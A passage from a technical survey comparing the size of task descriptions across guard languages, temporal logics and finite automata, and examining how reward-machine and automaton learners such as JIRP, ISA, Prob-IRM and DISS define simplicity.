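Interval guards avoid this problem. Fisman and colleagues define a monotonic algebra, in which the letters are ordered, as numbers are, and each atomic guard is an interval such as [20, 40), which includes 20 and excludes 40. Any Boolean combination of intervals equals a unique list of disjoint intervals that are as long as possible. For example, [0, 100) ∧ ([50, 150) ∨ [20, 40)) equals [20, 40) ∨ [50, 100). Each task that an automaton with interval guards can recognise therefore has one neat automaton with the fewest states and the longest possible intervals, and one standard normalized automaton, which lists the intervals on each transition in increasing order. Converting between the two forms also takes little computation, because the intersection of two intervals is an interval and the complement of an interval consists of at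 most two intervals. No ordering of the truth assignments to propositions makes every guard an interval in this way.

### Different guard languages, different orders

A Boolean guard can also be an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) instead of a formula. An OBDD tests propositions one at a time in a fixed order and follows a branch for each answer. Branches that need the same further tests share them. To test whether an odd number of k propositions are true, the diagram only has to track whether the number so far is odd or even. It needs 2k − 1 test nodes, while the disjunctive normal form needs k · 2^k − 1 nodes. For ten propositions, these are 19 and 10,239. Formulas that allow exclusive-or also need only 2k − 1 nodes.

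The savings are uneven, so a change of language can reverse which of two guards is simpler. Suppose three robots work in a warehouse, where aᵢ means "robot i is loaded" and bᵢ means "robot i is at the depot". One guard is "some loaded robot is at the depot", or (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ (a₃ ∧ b₃), and the other is "an odd number of the six propositions are true".

| Guard language | Loaded robot at the depot | Odd number of six |
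|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive normal form | 11 | 383 |
| Formulas with exclusive-or | 11 | 11 |
| OBDD, order a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ a₃ b₃ | 6 | 11 |
| OBDD, order a₁ a₂ a₃ b₁ b₂ b₃ | 14 | 11 |

The first two rows count formula nodes, and the last two count test nodes. The robot guard is far simpler in disjunctive normal form, the two guards are equally simple once exclusive-or is available, and the odd-number guard is simpler in the last row. Testing all the a's first takes many more nodes because the diagram must keep all eight combinations of loaded robots separate until it reaches the b's. With n robots, that order needs 2^(n+1) − 2 test nodes and the other needs only 2n, which for ten robots is 2,046 compared with 20.

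Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare more than a dozen such languages. They call one language at least as succinct as another if every sentence in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially longer. By this standard, disjunctive normal form and OBDDs are incomparable, even when each guard may use its best variable order. Both are strictly more succinct than listing all satisfying truth assignments, as a DFA's table does. They recommend identifying the operations an application needs, then choosing the most succinct language that supports them efficiently. This is a sensible engineering rule, but it gives no reason to think that a guard that is short in the chosen language is more likely to be the designer's.

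OBDDs also cannot shrink every large guard. *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (2026) restates the known result that almost all Boolean functions need OBDDs of exponential size, including some with very short formulas, such as conjunctions of two-proposition clauses without negation. Sentential decision diagrams branch on whole formulas instead of single propositions. *On the Relative Succinctness of Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2018) proves that some functions have small sentential diagrams but need exponential size as free binary decision diagrams, which may test propositions in a different order on each branch.

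In the sample with 4,096 automata, "p" remains the smallest guard for the first transition in all of these languages. The 15 alternatives depend on all three propositions, so each needs at least three tests or three leaves. Adding exclusive-or reduces the guard for an odd number of true propositions from 23 nodes to 5, which is still larger than "p".

Replacing a proposition has a larger effect. Let s mean "the lamp is lit", so that s is true when an odd number of switches are up, and suppose the robot's sensors report s, q and r instead of p, q and r. The same episodes become the successes [{s}] and [{s,q,r}] and the failures [∅] and [{q,r}], which is the original sample with s in place of p. "The lamp is lit" now has size 1, while "the first switch is up" becomes "an odd number of s, q and r are true", which has 23 nodes. Both sets of propositions carry the same information, so the preference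 for the first switch came entirely from the choice of sensors.

Another way to leave the size of guards out of the count is to turn them back into letters. *Simulation Algorithms for Symbolic Automata* (Holík, Lengál and colleagues, 2018) describes this technique, called mintermisation. It groups letters that satisfy exactly the same guards and treats each group as one new letter. The odd-number automaton has only two groups, odd letters and even letters, so its table shrinks to 2 × 2 = 4 entries. "p, then later q" has four groups and needs 3 × 4 = 12 entries. The odd-number task is again simpler by this count, because the count leaves out the description of each group. An automaton with n guards can have up to 2^n groups, and Holík and colleagues found that the number of transitions also grows considerably in practice.

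Some learners let the user choose the guard language. The guards in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) test the environment's raw state, such as the agent's coordinates. The learner either takes a list of possible guards from the user or fills in formula templates.

### Letters that no example contains

The 16 ways of completing the first row illustrate a general problem. When the alphabet is large, the sample doesn't determine how an automaton should treat most letters. Habermehl and Loulergue give an example in which 0 is a success and 100 is a failure. An automaton may then accept everything from 0 to 99, accept only 0, or put the cutoff at 50.

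SAI, the learner that they published in June 2026, has a fixed policy for such cases. It starts with an automaton whose guards are all "true", so only the length of a trace matters. It then tries to merge each new state with a finished one. If merging would cause a contradiction that later steps could not repair, it tries to accept the state as finished. If that also fails, it splits the interval on the transition that leads to the state. It places the split at the largest value in the sample that still lets it finish the new state without contradiction. In a worked example where 0 is a success and 100 a failure, it splits at 100, so the letters from 1 to 99 count as successes like 0, although a split at 50 would fit the sample equally well.

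An earlier learner for interval guards, by Fisman and colleagues, first discards traces whose letters do not seem to mark the start of an interval. It then learns a DFA from the rest and widens its letters into intervals. If the result contradicts the sample, the learner instead returns an automaton that accepts only the positive traces. Habermehl and Loulergue show how easily this happens by changing a single 100 to 99 in a sample from which SAI learns a two-state automaton. The earlier learner then discards the trace with 99, gets a result that contradicts the sample, and returns an automaton that accepts just two traces. SAI returns the same two-state automaton with one boundary moved to 99.

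Both methods have a guarantee based on characteristic samples. A characteristic sample for a task is a set of labelled traces from which the learner returns that task, with or without further correctly labelled traces. For an automaton with 10 states and 20 transitions, the formulas in Habermehl and Loulergue's comparison give up to 18,100 traces for the earlier method and 280 for SAI.

Fisman and colleagues call a class of automata efficiently identifiable if it has a polynomial-time learner together with a polynomial-time procedure that constructs a characteristic sample for every automaton in the class. DFAs and automata with interval guards have this property. Fisman and colleagues prove that automata with propositional guards lack it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

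The proof turns the sample-building procedure into a test for satisfiability. For any formula φ, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the one-letter traces whose letter satisfies φ, then constructs that automaton's characteristic sample. If φ can be true, the sample must contain a success, since otherwise the learner could not tell φ from "false". If φ can never be true, no success exists. So checking the sample for a success would solve the satisfiability problem in polynomial time.

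This theorem means that a designer with many propositions cannot count on a fast, general way to compute a set of examples that is sure to teach the intended guards. Because it concerns a general procedure for any number of propositions, a learner may still succeed on a particular sample, and with only three or four propositions the designer can list all the letters and use methods for DFAs.

Their second negative result concerns learners that ask questions, such as Angluin's L\*. A membership query asks about a single trace. An equivalence query proposes a whole automaton, which the teacher confirms or answers with a counterexample. Fisman and colleagues state that, with k propositions, some guard that is just a conjunction of k literals requires any learner to ask at least 2^k − 1 questions, whichever of the two kinds it uses. If only one letter is correct, each "no" to a membership query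 rules out just one letter, so ten propositions can require 1,023 questions.

Their argument has a gap for equivalence queries. A learner can first propose an automaton that accepts nothing. If only one letter is correct, the teacher's only possible counterexample is that letter, so the learner's second proposal will be right. The exponential bound is therefore convincing for a designer who only labels traces, but less so for one who can inspect a proposed automaton and point out a mistake.

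The measure of guard size also affects what counts as efficient learning. Argyros and D'Antoni had an earlier positive result for automata whose guards are OBDDs. Fisman and colleagues explain that it does not conflict with their own result because it allows the learner time that grows with the number of nodes in the diagrams, which can be exponential in the number of propositions. Learnability also depends on the guard language for automata that produce an output at every step, as reward machines do. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) gives a query learner for them and lists intervals of integers among the guard languages that satisfy its condition for learnability.

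For passive learning with propositional guards, Habermehl and Loulergue see three options: give up small characteristic samples, give up polynomial running time, or find conditions on the guard language under which both are possible. They expect the third to be the most promising.

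## How far can the size of a formula and the size of its automaton diverge?

Guards can make an automaton's transitions shorter to write, but they don't change the smallest number of states it needs. A temporal formula has no states, and its size can be smaller or larger than the automaton's. Some tasks with a short formula need a very large DFA, and some with a DFA of only two or three states can't be expressed in LTLf at all.

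### A short formula with a large automaton

Suppose a robot must sound a warning exactly three steps from the end of an episode. More generally, take the task "p held k steps from the end", where k = 1 means the last step. Its formula is

F(p ∧ X…X ¬X true),

with k − 1 plain X operators before the negation. The part ¬X true holds only at the last step, because X true requires a next step. The formula has the nodes F, ∧ and p, the k − 1 X's, and then ¬, X and true, so its tree size is k + 5.

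A DFA reads the trace from the beginning, with no advance sign of where it ends. Any of the last k steps read so far could turn out to be the kth from the end, so the state must record whether p held at each of them. If two histories of k steps differ in whether p held at step i, adding i − 1 steps without p to both makes step i the kth from the end, so one trace succeeds and the other fails. The two histories must therefore lead to different states. There are 2^k histories of k steps, so a DFA needs at least 2^k states. That many is also enough, because a state can record the last k values of p, with steps before the start counted as steps without p.

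| k | Tree size | DFA states | Entries in the letter table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 15 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

The difference in size affects how many examples a learner needs for a guarantee of accuracy. For k = 10, the formula takes 60 bits at four bits per node. The automaton's table takes 21,504 bits, with ten bits for each entry and one for each state to mark whether it accepts. By the counting argument behind the theorem of Blumer and colleagues, 446 independent traces are enough to be 99 per cent certain that every formula of at most 60 bits that fits them misclassifies at most a tenth of the traces the environment produces. The same argument requires about 141,500 traces for tables of up to 21,504 bits. A learner may succeed with fewer traces than the argument requires.

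### Remembering every block so far

The gap can be larger still. The usual conversion from a formula to a DFA has two stages, and each can cause exponential growth. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts a trace if at least one run ends in an accepting state. The second turns this into a DFA whose states are sets of the nondeterministic automaton's states. For "p held k steps from the end", only the second stage causes exponential growth, since a nondeterministic automaton with k + 1 states is enough.

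Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, give a formula for which the two stages together cause doubly exponential growth. Its traces consist of the symbols 0, 1, # and &, with one proposition for each symbol and exactly one true at a time. The & occurs at most once. If it occurs and the trace ends in a block of n bits between two # signs, that block must also appear before the &. With n = 2, the trace #01#10#&#10# satisfies the formula and #01#10#&#11# violates it.

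The formula is short because it never lists the possible blocks. An F operator picks out one block before the &, and n conjuncts compare it with the final block, one bit at a time. The conjunct for bit i is

(Xⁱ 0 ∧ G(E → Xⁱ 0)) ∨ (Xⁱ 1 ∧ G(E → Xⁱ 1)),

where Xⁱ stands for i X operators in a row and E is true only at the # that opens the final block. E is built like the end of the warning formula: it consists of n + 1 X operators followed by ¬X true. Each conjunct has a length proportional to n, so the whole formula has a length proportional to n².

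When a DFA reaches the &, its state must already record the complete set of blocks that have appeared, because any block could still turn out to be the final one. If two histories end in & and contain different sets of blocks, some block w appears in only one of them. Appending #w# to both makes one trace succeed and the other fail, so the histories must lead to different states. There are 2^n blocks and therefore 2^(2^n) sets of blocks, so the DFA has at least that many states. With n = 5, the formula has fewer than 400 nodes, and the DFA has more than four billion states.

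Since the formula's length m grows with n², this family only gives a lower bound of 2^(2^(c√m)) states for some constant c. Kupferman and Rosenberg (2010), in *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*, removed the square root for temporal logic on infinite traces. Their lower bound matches the known upper bound, so doubly exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for this logic. The formulas that achieve it are hard to write correctly. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) had to correct both of the paper's formula families when they added them to Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata.

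*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* proves a similar result for infinite traces encoded as finite ones, with formulas of size linear in n whose DFAs have at least 2^(2^n) states. Teaching a formula through examples can therefore take doubly exponential effort if the procedure first builds the DFA and then a characteristic sample for it. More efficient procedures that avoid the automaton may exist, but nobody has found one for the general case.

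### Small automata without a formula

In the other direction, the task "an odd number of presses" needs only two states but has no LTLf formula, because a formula can count repetitions only up to a limit set by its temporal depth (the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another). Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022) prove this limit in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, extending a theorem by Wolper. For any beginning u, non-empty block of letters v and ending t, a formula of temporal depth n has the same truth value whether there are i or j copies of v between u and t, provided i and j are both greater than n.

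They state the theorem for infinite traces and transfer it to finite ones by adding a marker for the end. For traces that consist only of presses, a direct proof is short. The claim is that a formula of depth n has the same truth value on all traces of more than n presses. The proof builds up the formula from its parts:

- A formula of depth 0 has no temporal operators, so it depends only on the first letter, which is a press in all these traces.
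- If the claim holds for φ and ψ, it holds for ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ.
- X φ is true on i presses exactly when φ is true on i − 1 presses. If X φ has depth n, then φ has depth n − 1, and i − 1 is greater than n − 1.
- If φ U ψ has depth n, then φ and ψ have depth at most n − 1, so each has a constant truth value as long as n or more presses remain. If ψ is true there, φ U ψ is true immediately. If not, ψ must become true when fewer than n presses remain, with φ true until then. That condition is the same for every trace of more than n presses, because all of them end with the same n presses and φ has a constant value before that.

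F and G are defined using U, so they need no separate treatment. A formula of depth n is either true for both n + 1 and n + 2 presses or false for both. Exactly one of these numbers is odd, so no formula of any depth can describe "an odd number of presses".

The proof also shows that even a formula that is correct only on traces of up to m steps needs a temporal depth of at least m − 1, because it must distinguish m − 1 presses from m. The nested exclusive-or formula for the first m steps has exactly this depth, so changing its Boolean operators cannot reduce it.

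Some tasks that sound no more mathematical run into the same limit. Suppose a robot must send a signal on the first, third and fifth steps and so on, and may do anything in between. A DFA needs three states: signal due, no signal due, and failed. Consider i signals followed by one silent step. This trace succeeds only if the silent step has an even position, which means that i is odd. No formula can tell odd from even for every i, so the task has none. If the robot must instead stay silent on the even steps, a formula exists:

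p ∧ G(X true → (p xor X p)).

It works because each step need only be compared with the next one.

A task has a formula exactly when some counter-free automaton recognizes it. In the notation of Boker and colleagues, an automaton is counter-free if, for every state q, every non-empty sequence of letters u and every n ≥ 1, reading u n times from q leads back to q exactly when reading u once does. The two-state automaton for odd numbers of presses violates this condition, because two presses lead from the initial state back to itself but one press does not. The coffee automaton satisfies it, because it can never return to a state it has left. If reading a sequence several times ends in the starting state, the automaton was therefore still in that state after the first reading.

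A task has an LTLf formula exactly when its smallest DFA is counter-free. The test uses the smallest DFA because a larger one can count without changing which traces it accepts. For example, an automaton that switches between two accepting states at each press is not counter-free, but it accepts every trace, as the formula "true" does.

Some other logics have the formulas that LTLf lacks. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi introduced alongside their account of LTLf, adds regular expressions to the temporal operators and can describe every task that a DFA can. Switching a learner to this logic makes "an odd number of presses" available as a candidate.

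### How long a formula can a small automaton need?

For tasks that have a formula, Boker and colleagues determine how long the formula must be compared with the automaton when traces use a single letter and so differ only in length. By the theorem on repetitions, a formula of depth n accepts either all lengths above n or none of them. A task therefore has a formula exactly when all traces above some length get the same verdict.

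A DFA with n states for such a task gives the same verdict on all inputs of length n or more. A formula can list the verdicts for shorter inputs, so its size grows only linearly with n. Boker and colleagues prove that for nondeterministic automata the growth is quadratic. In their example, a loop of k + 1 states with one shortcut past a state accepts exactly the lengths that are sums of k's and (k + 1)'s. When k is 10, the longest length it rejects is 89. The automaton has 11 states, but a formula must distinguish length 89 from length 90 and so needs at least 89 nested temporal operators.

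Besides offering a choice of next states, alternating automata can require that several continuations all succeed. With 2n states, such an automaton can simulate an n-bit counter and accept exactly the traces of length 2^(n−1). Twenty states are therefore enough to accept exactly the traces of 512 steps, while any formula for that task needs at least 512 nested temporal operators. Boker and colleagues prove that formulas of linear, quadratic and exponential size are always enough for the three kinds of automata, respectively, and that some tasks need formulas that large.

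With more than one letter, the translation gives only an upper bound on formula size. It first breaks a counter-free automaton with n states into a cascade, a sequence of simple automata, each of which reads the trace together with the current states of the automata before it. In each component, a given input either leaves the state unchanged or resets it to one particular state. The cascade may need up to 2^n components with up to 2^n states each. The translation then builds formulas that describe how to get from one combination of states to another, starting with no components and adding one at a time. Each new component puts formulas from the previous stage inside other formulas from that stage, which roughly squares their length. The final formula's temporal depth is at most doubly exponential in n, and its length is at most triply exponential.

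These bounds are for infinite traces. For finite traces, Boker and colleagues credit Wilke with a 1999 translation that is only doubly exponential. They chose their own approach partly because it preserves the logical form of some important classes of tasks, such as "something bad never happens".

An upper bound guarantees that a formula of at most a certain length exists, but a much shorter one may exist. For a three-state automaton over four letters, such as the coffee automaton, the cascade may have eight components. The bound that Boker and colleagues prove on the length of one of their basic formulas is then a number with more than 200,000 digits, while the coffee formula has five nodes. They knew of no proof that translating any family of counter-free DFAs requires formulas that grow faster than linearly in the number of states.

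Newer results have lowered the upper bounds on the size of particular translations. *The Σ-Chain Product* (2026) introduces a more compact way of combining reset automata and translates a chain of n of them into a formula with past operators whose shared size is quadratic in n. Translating the same language through an ordinary cascade can produce exponentially more subformulas.

A large upper bound may reflect the method of proof and greatly overstate how long the formulas have to be, as happened with a related problem. Every temporal formula on infinite traces has an equivalent in a normal form that limits the nesting of operators such as F and G. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, recount that the original proof went through automata and caused non-elementary growth, which no fixed number of stacked exponentials can bound.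 A later method by Esparza, Rubio and Sickert rewrites the formula directly, with only singly exponential growth.

A formula can be long even when its automaton has very few states, because there may be many propositions. Boker and colleagues treat each letter as a single symbol in most of their analysis, so their remark about lower bounds concerns growth with the number of states. Ten propositions give 1,024 letters, so there are 2^1024 tasks of the form "the first step satisfies condition g". Each has a DFA with at most three states. If formulas are built from 18 symbols (the ten propositions, true, and seven operators), fewer than 2^1018 of them have 244 nodes or fewer. More than 98 per cent of the tasks can therefore only be expressed by formulas with at least 245 nodes. The DFA's transition table is even longer, with 3,072 entries, so the automaton is simpler than the formula only for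 a learner that counts states and ignores transitions.

### Operators that look back

Pure-past temporal logic describes a trace from its last step backwards. Y φ ("yesterday") is true if there is a previous step and φ is true there. φ S ψ ("since") is the past counterpart of until. O φ ("once") means φ is true now or was true at some earlier step, and H φ ("historically") means φ has been true at every step so far. A trace satisfies a past formula if the formula is true at the last step.

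Past operators give short formulas for some tasks. The task "p held k steps from the end" is p preceded by k − 1 Y operators, a formula with k nodes. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2024), in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*, give an example from planning, where "reach the goal while always obeying the safety rule" is written goal ∧ H safety_rule.

LTLf and pure-past logic can describe the same tasks, but their formulas lead to automata of different sizes. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) notes that the DFA for a past formula is at most singly exponential in the formula's size, and that a compact version, which describes the DFA's states with Boolean variables, can be built in linear time. For "p held k steps from the end", the compact version needs k variables. At each step, the first variable takes the current value of p,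 and each of the others takes the previous value of the variable before it. When k = 10, the DFA has 1,024 states, but the compact version needs only ten variables and ten short update rules, so the exponential gap between formula and automaton disappears in this notation.

The limit on past formulas also implies that formulas with future operators are sometimes exponentially shorter. Suppose a past formula of size s describes the task in which the final block must have appeared before the &. Then the task has a DFA with at most 2^(cs) states, for some constant c. Every DFA for this task has at least 2^(2^n) states, so s must be at least 2^n / c. The LTLf formula for the same task has length proportional to n².

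Reversing the traces gives a task whose formula is shorter with past operators than with future ones. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*, use the fact that replacing X with Y and U with S in a formula produces a past formula for the reversed traces. Making these replacements in the block formula gives a short past formula for the mirrored task, which requires that if the trace begins with a block of n bits, the same block appears after the &. A short LTLf formula for the mirrored task would turn into a short past formula for the original task, but the original has no short past formula. Every LTLf formula for the mirrored task is therefore exponentially long.

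This long formula leaves the question about small automata open, because the automaton for the mirrored task is also large. A DFA for that task must store the first block, which takes on the order of n · 2^n states. The formula's length is also exponential in n, but the argument does not prove that it must exceed the size of the automaton.

*LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) proves a sharper result in both directions. Each logic can express some family of tasks with formulas of size proportional to n, while every equivalent formula in the other logic has size at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Neither logic is therefore more compact in general. An exercise in *Introduction to Verification* (2012), a course in the French master's programme MPRI, shows how past operators can shorten formulas over infinite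 traces. The task requires that whenever n propositions have the same values as at the first step, one further proposition also has its original value. A formula with past operators can compare each proposition with its value at the first step, so its length is proportional to n, whereas a formula with only future operators cannot refer back and must grow exponentially with n.

The following table separates the sizes proved sufficient on finite traces from those proved necessary for some tasks. Sizes are relative to the size of the original formula or the number of states in the original automaton.

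| Translation | Always sufficient | Sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf formula to DFA | doubly exponential | doubly exponential |
| Past formula to DFA | exponential | exponential |
| LTLf formula to past formula, or the reverse | triply exponential | exponential |
| Counter-free DFA to LTLf formula, letters counted as single symbols | doubly exponential | linear |

### Do the worst cases occur in practice?

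Zhu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this question, although their aim was to find out which of two classical algorithms is better at producing the smallest DFA for an LTLf formula. Their application was reactive synthesis, which constructs a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does.

Hopcroft's algorithm builds a DFA and merges equivalent states. For this approach, Zhu and colleagues used the tool MONA, which builds small DFAs for the parts of a formula and minimises the result each time it combines them. Brzozowski's algorithm reverses an automaton, makes it deterministic, then repeats both steps. For this approach, they first built the smallest DFA for the reversed traces. That DFA is at most exponential in the formula's size, while the DFA for the original traces can be doubly exponential, so in theory starting from the reversed traces should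 help.

The experiments used 1,000 random formulas, each a conjunction of smaller ones, and three families of formulas that describe two-player games: Single-Counter, Double-Counters and Nim. Each run had a limit of 1,000 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory. Hopcroft's algorithm solved many more cases than either of two versions of Brzozowski's.

The sizes of the automata explain the result. For many of the random formulas, the DFAs for the original and the reversed traces had about the same number of states. In several cases the reversed-trace DFA was smaller, but not exponentially smaller. In the game families, the DFA for the original traces was smaller, except in a few small instances of Nim. In the counter games, where the formula's length is proportional to the number of bits in the counter, both DFAs grew exponentially. Doubly exponential growth did not appear. Zhu and colleagues conclude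 that the worst cases may be very rare.

Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi studied temporal formulas for monitoring SystemC hardware models and found that the smallest DFA was often orders of magnitude smaller than the corresponding nondeterministic automaton, although in theory it can be exponentially larger. *DeepDFA* similarly describes the DFAs of LTLf formulas as often quite small in practice.

This evidence suggests that doubly exponential growth is unusual, but the experiments could measure only the automata that the tools managed to build. The synthesis runs that failed on random formulas had run out of memory. The benchmarks also come from synthesis and hardware monitoring, and may not resemble the tasks that people demonstrate to a learner. Even in these benchmarks, the DFAs for the counter formulas grew exponentially.

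Exponential growth also occurs in ordinary tasks. Suppose a robot must visit n places in any order, and aᵢ means "the robot is at place i". The formula is F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ … ∧ F aₙ, which has 3n − 1 nodes. If the order is fixed, the formula becomes F(a₁ ∧ F(a₂ ∧ … F aₙ)), which also has 3n − 1 nodes. The DFA for the fixed order only records how many places the robot has visited in sequence, so it needs n + 1 states. The DFA for any order must record which places the robot has visited, so it needs 2^n states. For ten places, both formulas have 29 nodes, but the fixed-order DFA has 11 states and the any-order DFA has 1,024.

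A learner can return the wrong task even when the gap is much smaller than this. Visiting three places in any order takes 8 formula nodes and 8 states, while visiting four places in a fixed order takes 11 nodes and 5 states. A learner that minimises tree size would prefer the first task, for the formulas as written, and one that minimises state count would prefer the second.

Shorter formulas might exist for those two tasks, but the theorem on repetitions gives a pair for which no shorter formula could undo the reversal:

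| Task | Smallest tree size | DFA states |
|---|---|---|
| p held four steps from the end | at most 9 | 16 |
| The episode lasts at least ten steps | 10 | 11 |

The formula for the second task is "true" preceded by nine X operators. Any formula for this task must distinguish nine-step traces from ten-step traces, so it needs at least nine temporal operators and one leaf. Both tasks fit a sample in which the only success is a ten-step trace where p holds only at the seventh step, and the only failure is [∅]. Given only these two candidates, a learner that minimises tree size would choose "p held four steps from the end", and one that minimises states would choose "at least ten steps". The two tasks differ on the four-step trace [p ∅ ∅ ∅], which only the first accepts.

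## What do existing learners count as size, and does it matter in experiments?

Most working learners minimise one quantity, cap another and simplify the traces beforehand. Each of these choices can change the task they return.

### States first, then rules

JIRP, the algorithm in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, alternates between training an agent and inferring a reward machine. It stores every episode whose rewards the current machine gets wrong. It then looks for a machine with the fewest states that gives the right reward at every step of every stored episode. The machine reads complete letters, so neither guards nor the number of transitions affects the ranking of machines.

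The paper calls this requirement an Occam's razor strategy, and its main theorem depends on it. If every inferred machine is minimal and the episodes are long enough, the agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy. But this convergence doesn't require measuring size in states. Another measure, such as the number of bits in a fixed code, would also work if only finitely many machines are no larger than the correct one, because the stored episodes can then eventually rule out every wrong machine among them.

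The experiments do not test the objective either. Finding a smallest machine is NP-complete, so JIRP's implementation uses a polynomial-time method. In one scenario, a car had to obey right-of-way rules while driving through a residential area. JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while two baselines still earned almost no reward after as many as two million. Neither baseline inferred a reward machine, so the result is evidence for inferring one, but it is little help in deciding how to measure its size.

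Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method, ISA, learns automata with guards by passing the traces to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. For a given set of states, ILASP finds the smallest set of transition rules under which every success ends in the accepting state, every dead end in the rejecting state, and every unfinished episode in neither. One rule declares each edge, and one more represents each literal in its guard. Loops need no rules. The coffee automaton without a rejecting state has three edges, with the guards c ∧ ¬o, c ∧ o and o, so it needs 3 + 5 = 8 rules.

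ISA adds a state only when no automaton with the current number of states fits, so it minimises states first and rules second. In the sample that 4,096 automata fit, an edge with the guard "p" takes two rules, one for the edge and one for the literal. The condition "an odd number of p, q and r are true" takes 16, because it needs four edges with three literals each.

ISA can also exclude tasks altogether, because the user sets a limit, κ, on the number of edges from one state to another. With κ = 1, every guard is a single conjunction, and no automaton can express "at some step, an odd number of p, q and r are true", however many states it has. The first letter can complete this task, so the guard from the initial state to the accepting state would have to pick out exactly the four letters in which an odd number are true, which a single conjunction cannot do.

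The other choice is that no transition leaves the accepting state. This makes sense where success ends the episode, but no ISA automaton can then fit the five button traces, because one that accepts [p] must also accept [p p]. ISA therefore can't learn the lamp's task or the call button's, whatever their sizes.

### Trading size against errors and predictions

Sensors sometimes report the wrong letter, and an automaton that fits every faulty trace will include the faults. Prob-IRM, the learner in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, therefore minimises a sum:

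length of the rules + penalties for the traces they get wrong.

It samples several plausible versions of each noisy trace. The penalty for getting a version wrong is higher if that version turns up often, and lower if there are many other examples of the same kind (success, dead end or unfinished). In a toy example from the paper, a rule of length 2 explains both traces, but each trace has a penalty of only 1. The empty set of rules gets one trace wrong and scores 1, which is lower than the rule's score of 2, so the learner returns the empty set.

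Prob-IRM cannot search for the fewest states as ISA does, because a learner that may ignore traces for a penalty could stop too early, with too few states. It instead uses a fixed maximum of ten states, with κ = 1. The total penalty available, chosen by a random search on the coffee task, determines how many errors a simpler machine may make, so in this learner the preference for simplicity can outweigh the examples.

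Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, reject the smallest machine for a different reason. In their example, pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in a green or a blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A machine that outputs a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie predicts every reward, but it doesn't help the agent find a cookie because it doesn't track where the cookie might be.

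They look instead for a machine that makes the next letter as predictable as possible:

minimise Σ log |N(u, σ)|, with at most u_max states.

The sum runs over all steps of all traces. At each step, u is the machine's state, σ is the current letter, and N(u, σ) is the set of letters that follow σ in state u anywhere in the traces. Suppose the agent is in the hallway. A machine without memory must allow for six next letters: the hallway again, the orange room with the button, and the green and blue rooms, each with or without a cookie. A machine whose state records that the cookie is in the green room must allow for only four, which reduces this step's contribution from log 6 to log 4.

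The cap on the number of states is the only pressure towards simplicity. The objective itself gives no reason to use fewer states, because splitting a state in two can never enlarge a set of following letters. The paper compares three machines for the cookie example, including one with three states and one with four. All of them give the same rewards, so they describe the same task, but they differ in what they help the agent remember. Choosing well among them therefore shows that a learner has found useful memory, not that it has worked out what the designer meant.

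### Counting bits

DISS, the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, learns from demonstrations without labels. It looks for the task φ with the lowest energy:

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · h(φ).

The size is again the length of the task's code. The surprise h is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent pursuing φ, with some randomness in its choices, would produce the demonstrations. The weight θ is 1 in the experiments.

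The search starts with no labelled examples and repeats three steps. It samples a small DFA that fits the current examples. It then looks for a path that would make the demonstrations less surprising if its label under this DFA were reversed. Finally, it adds the path with its new label to the examples, sometimes returning to an earlier set that gave low energy. If a demonstrator makes a detour, DISS may label the direct route a failure, so that the next DFA must reject that route and thereby account for the detour.

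Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, write out the length of the code for a DFA. With n states, L letters, a accepting states and m transitions that lead to a different state, it is

3 + 2 log n + 2 log L + (a + 1) log n + m (log L + 2 log n).

The description must specify a letter and two states for each of the m transitions. For a fixed alphabet, specifying the states takes up most of the description, so size grows as m log n, where n is the number of states, and loops add nothing to it.

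The following table lists the objectives of these learners, together with those of the learners from earlier sections.

| Learner | Notation | What it minimises | Limits and free parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP | Reward machine over letters | States | Must fit every stored reward |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | Automaton with guards | States, then transition rules | At most κ edges between two states; loops free |
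| Chukharev and Chivilikhin | Automaton with guards | States, then guard nodes | Optional limit on the size of each guard |
| Prob-IRM | Automaton with guards | Rule length plus penalties for errors | At most ten states; loops free |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | Reward machine over letters | Uncertainty about the next letter | Cap on states |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | DFA | Bits plus surprise of the demonstrations | Loops free |
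| Neider and Gavran | Temporal formula | Distinct subformulas | Must fit every label |
| Bathie and colleagues | Temporal formula | Nodes in the syntax tree | Must fit every label |

### Are DFAs a neutral choice?

One reason Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give for using DFAs in their experiments is that DFAs form a very large and mostly unstructured class, which let them study the search "without introducing too many inductive biases". This is fair as a claim about which tasks the class contains, since DFAs can express D, "an odd number of presses", and LTLf formulas cannot. But DISS also needs an order of preference among DFAs, and its code supplies a strong one.

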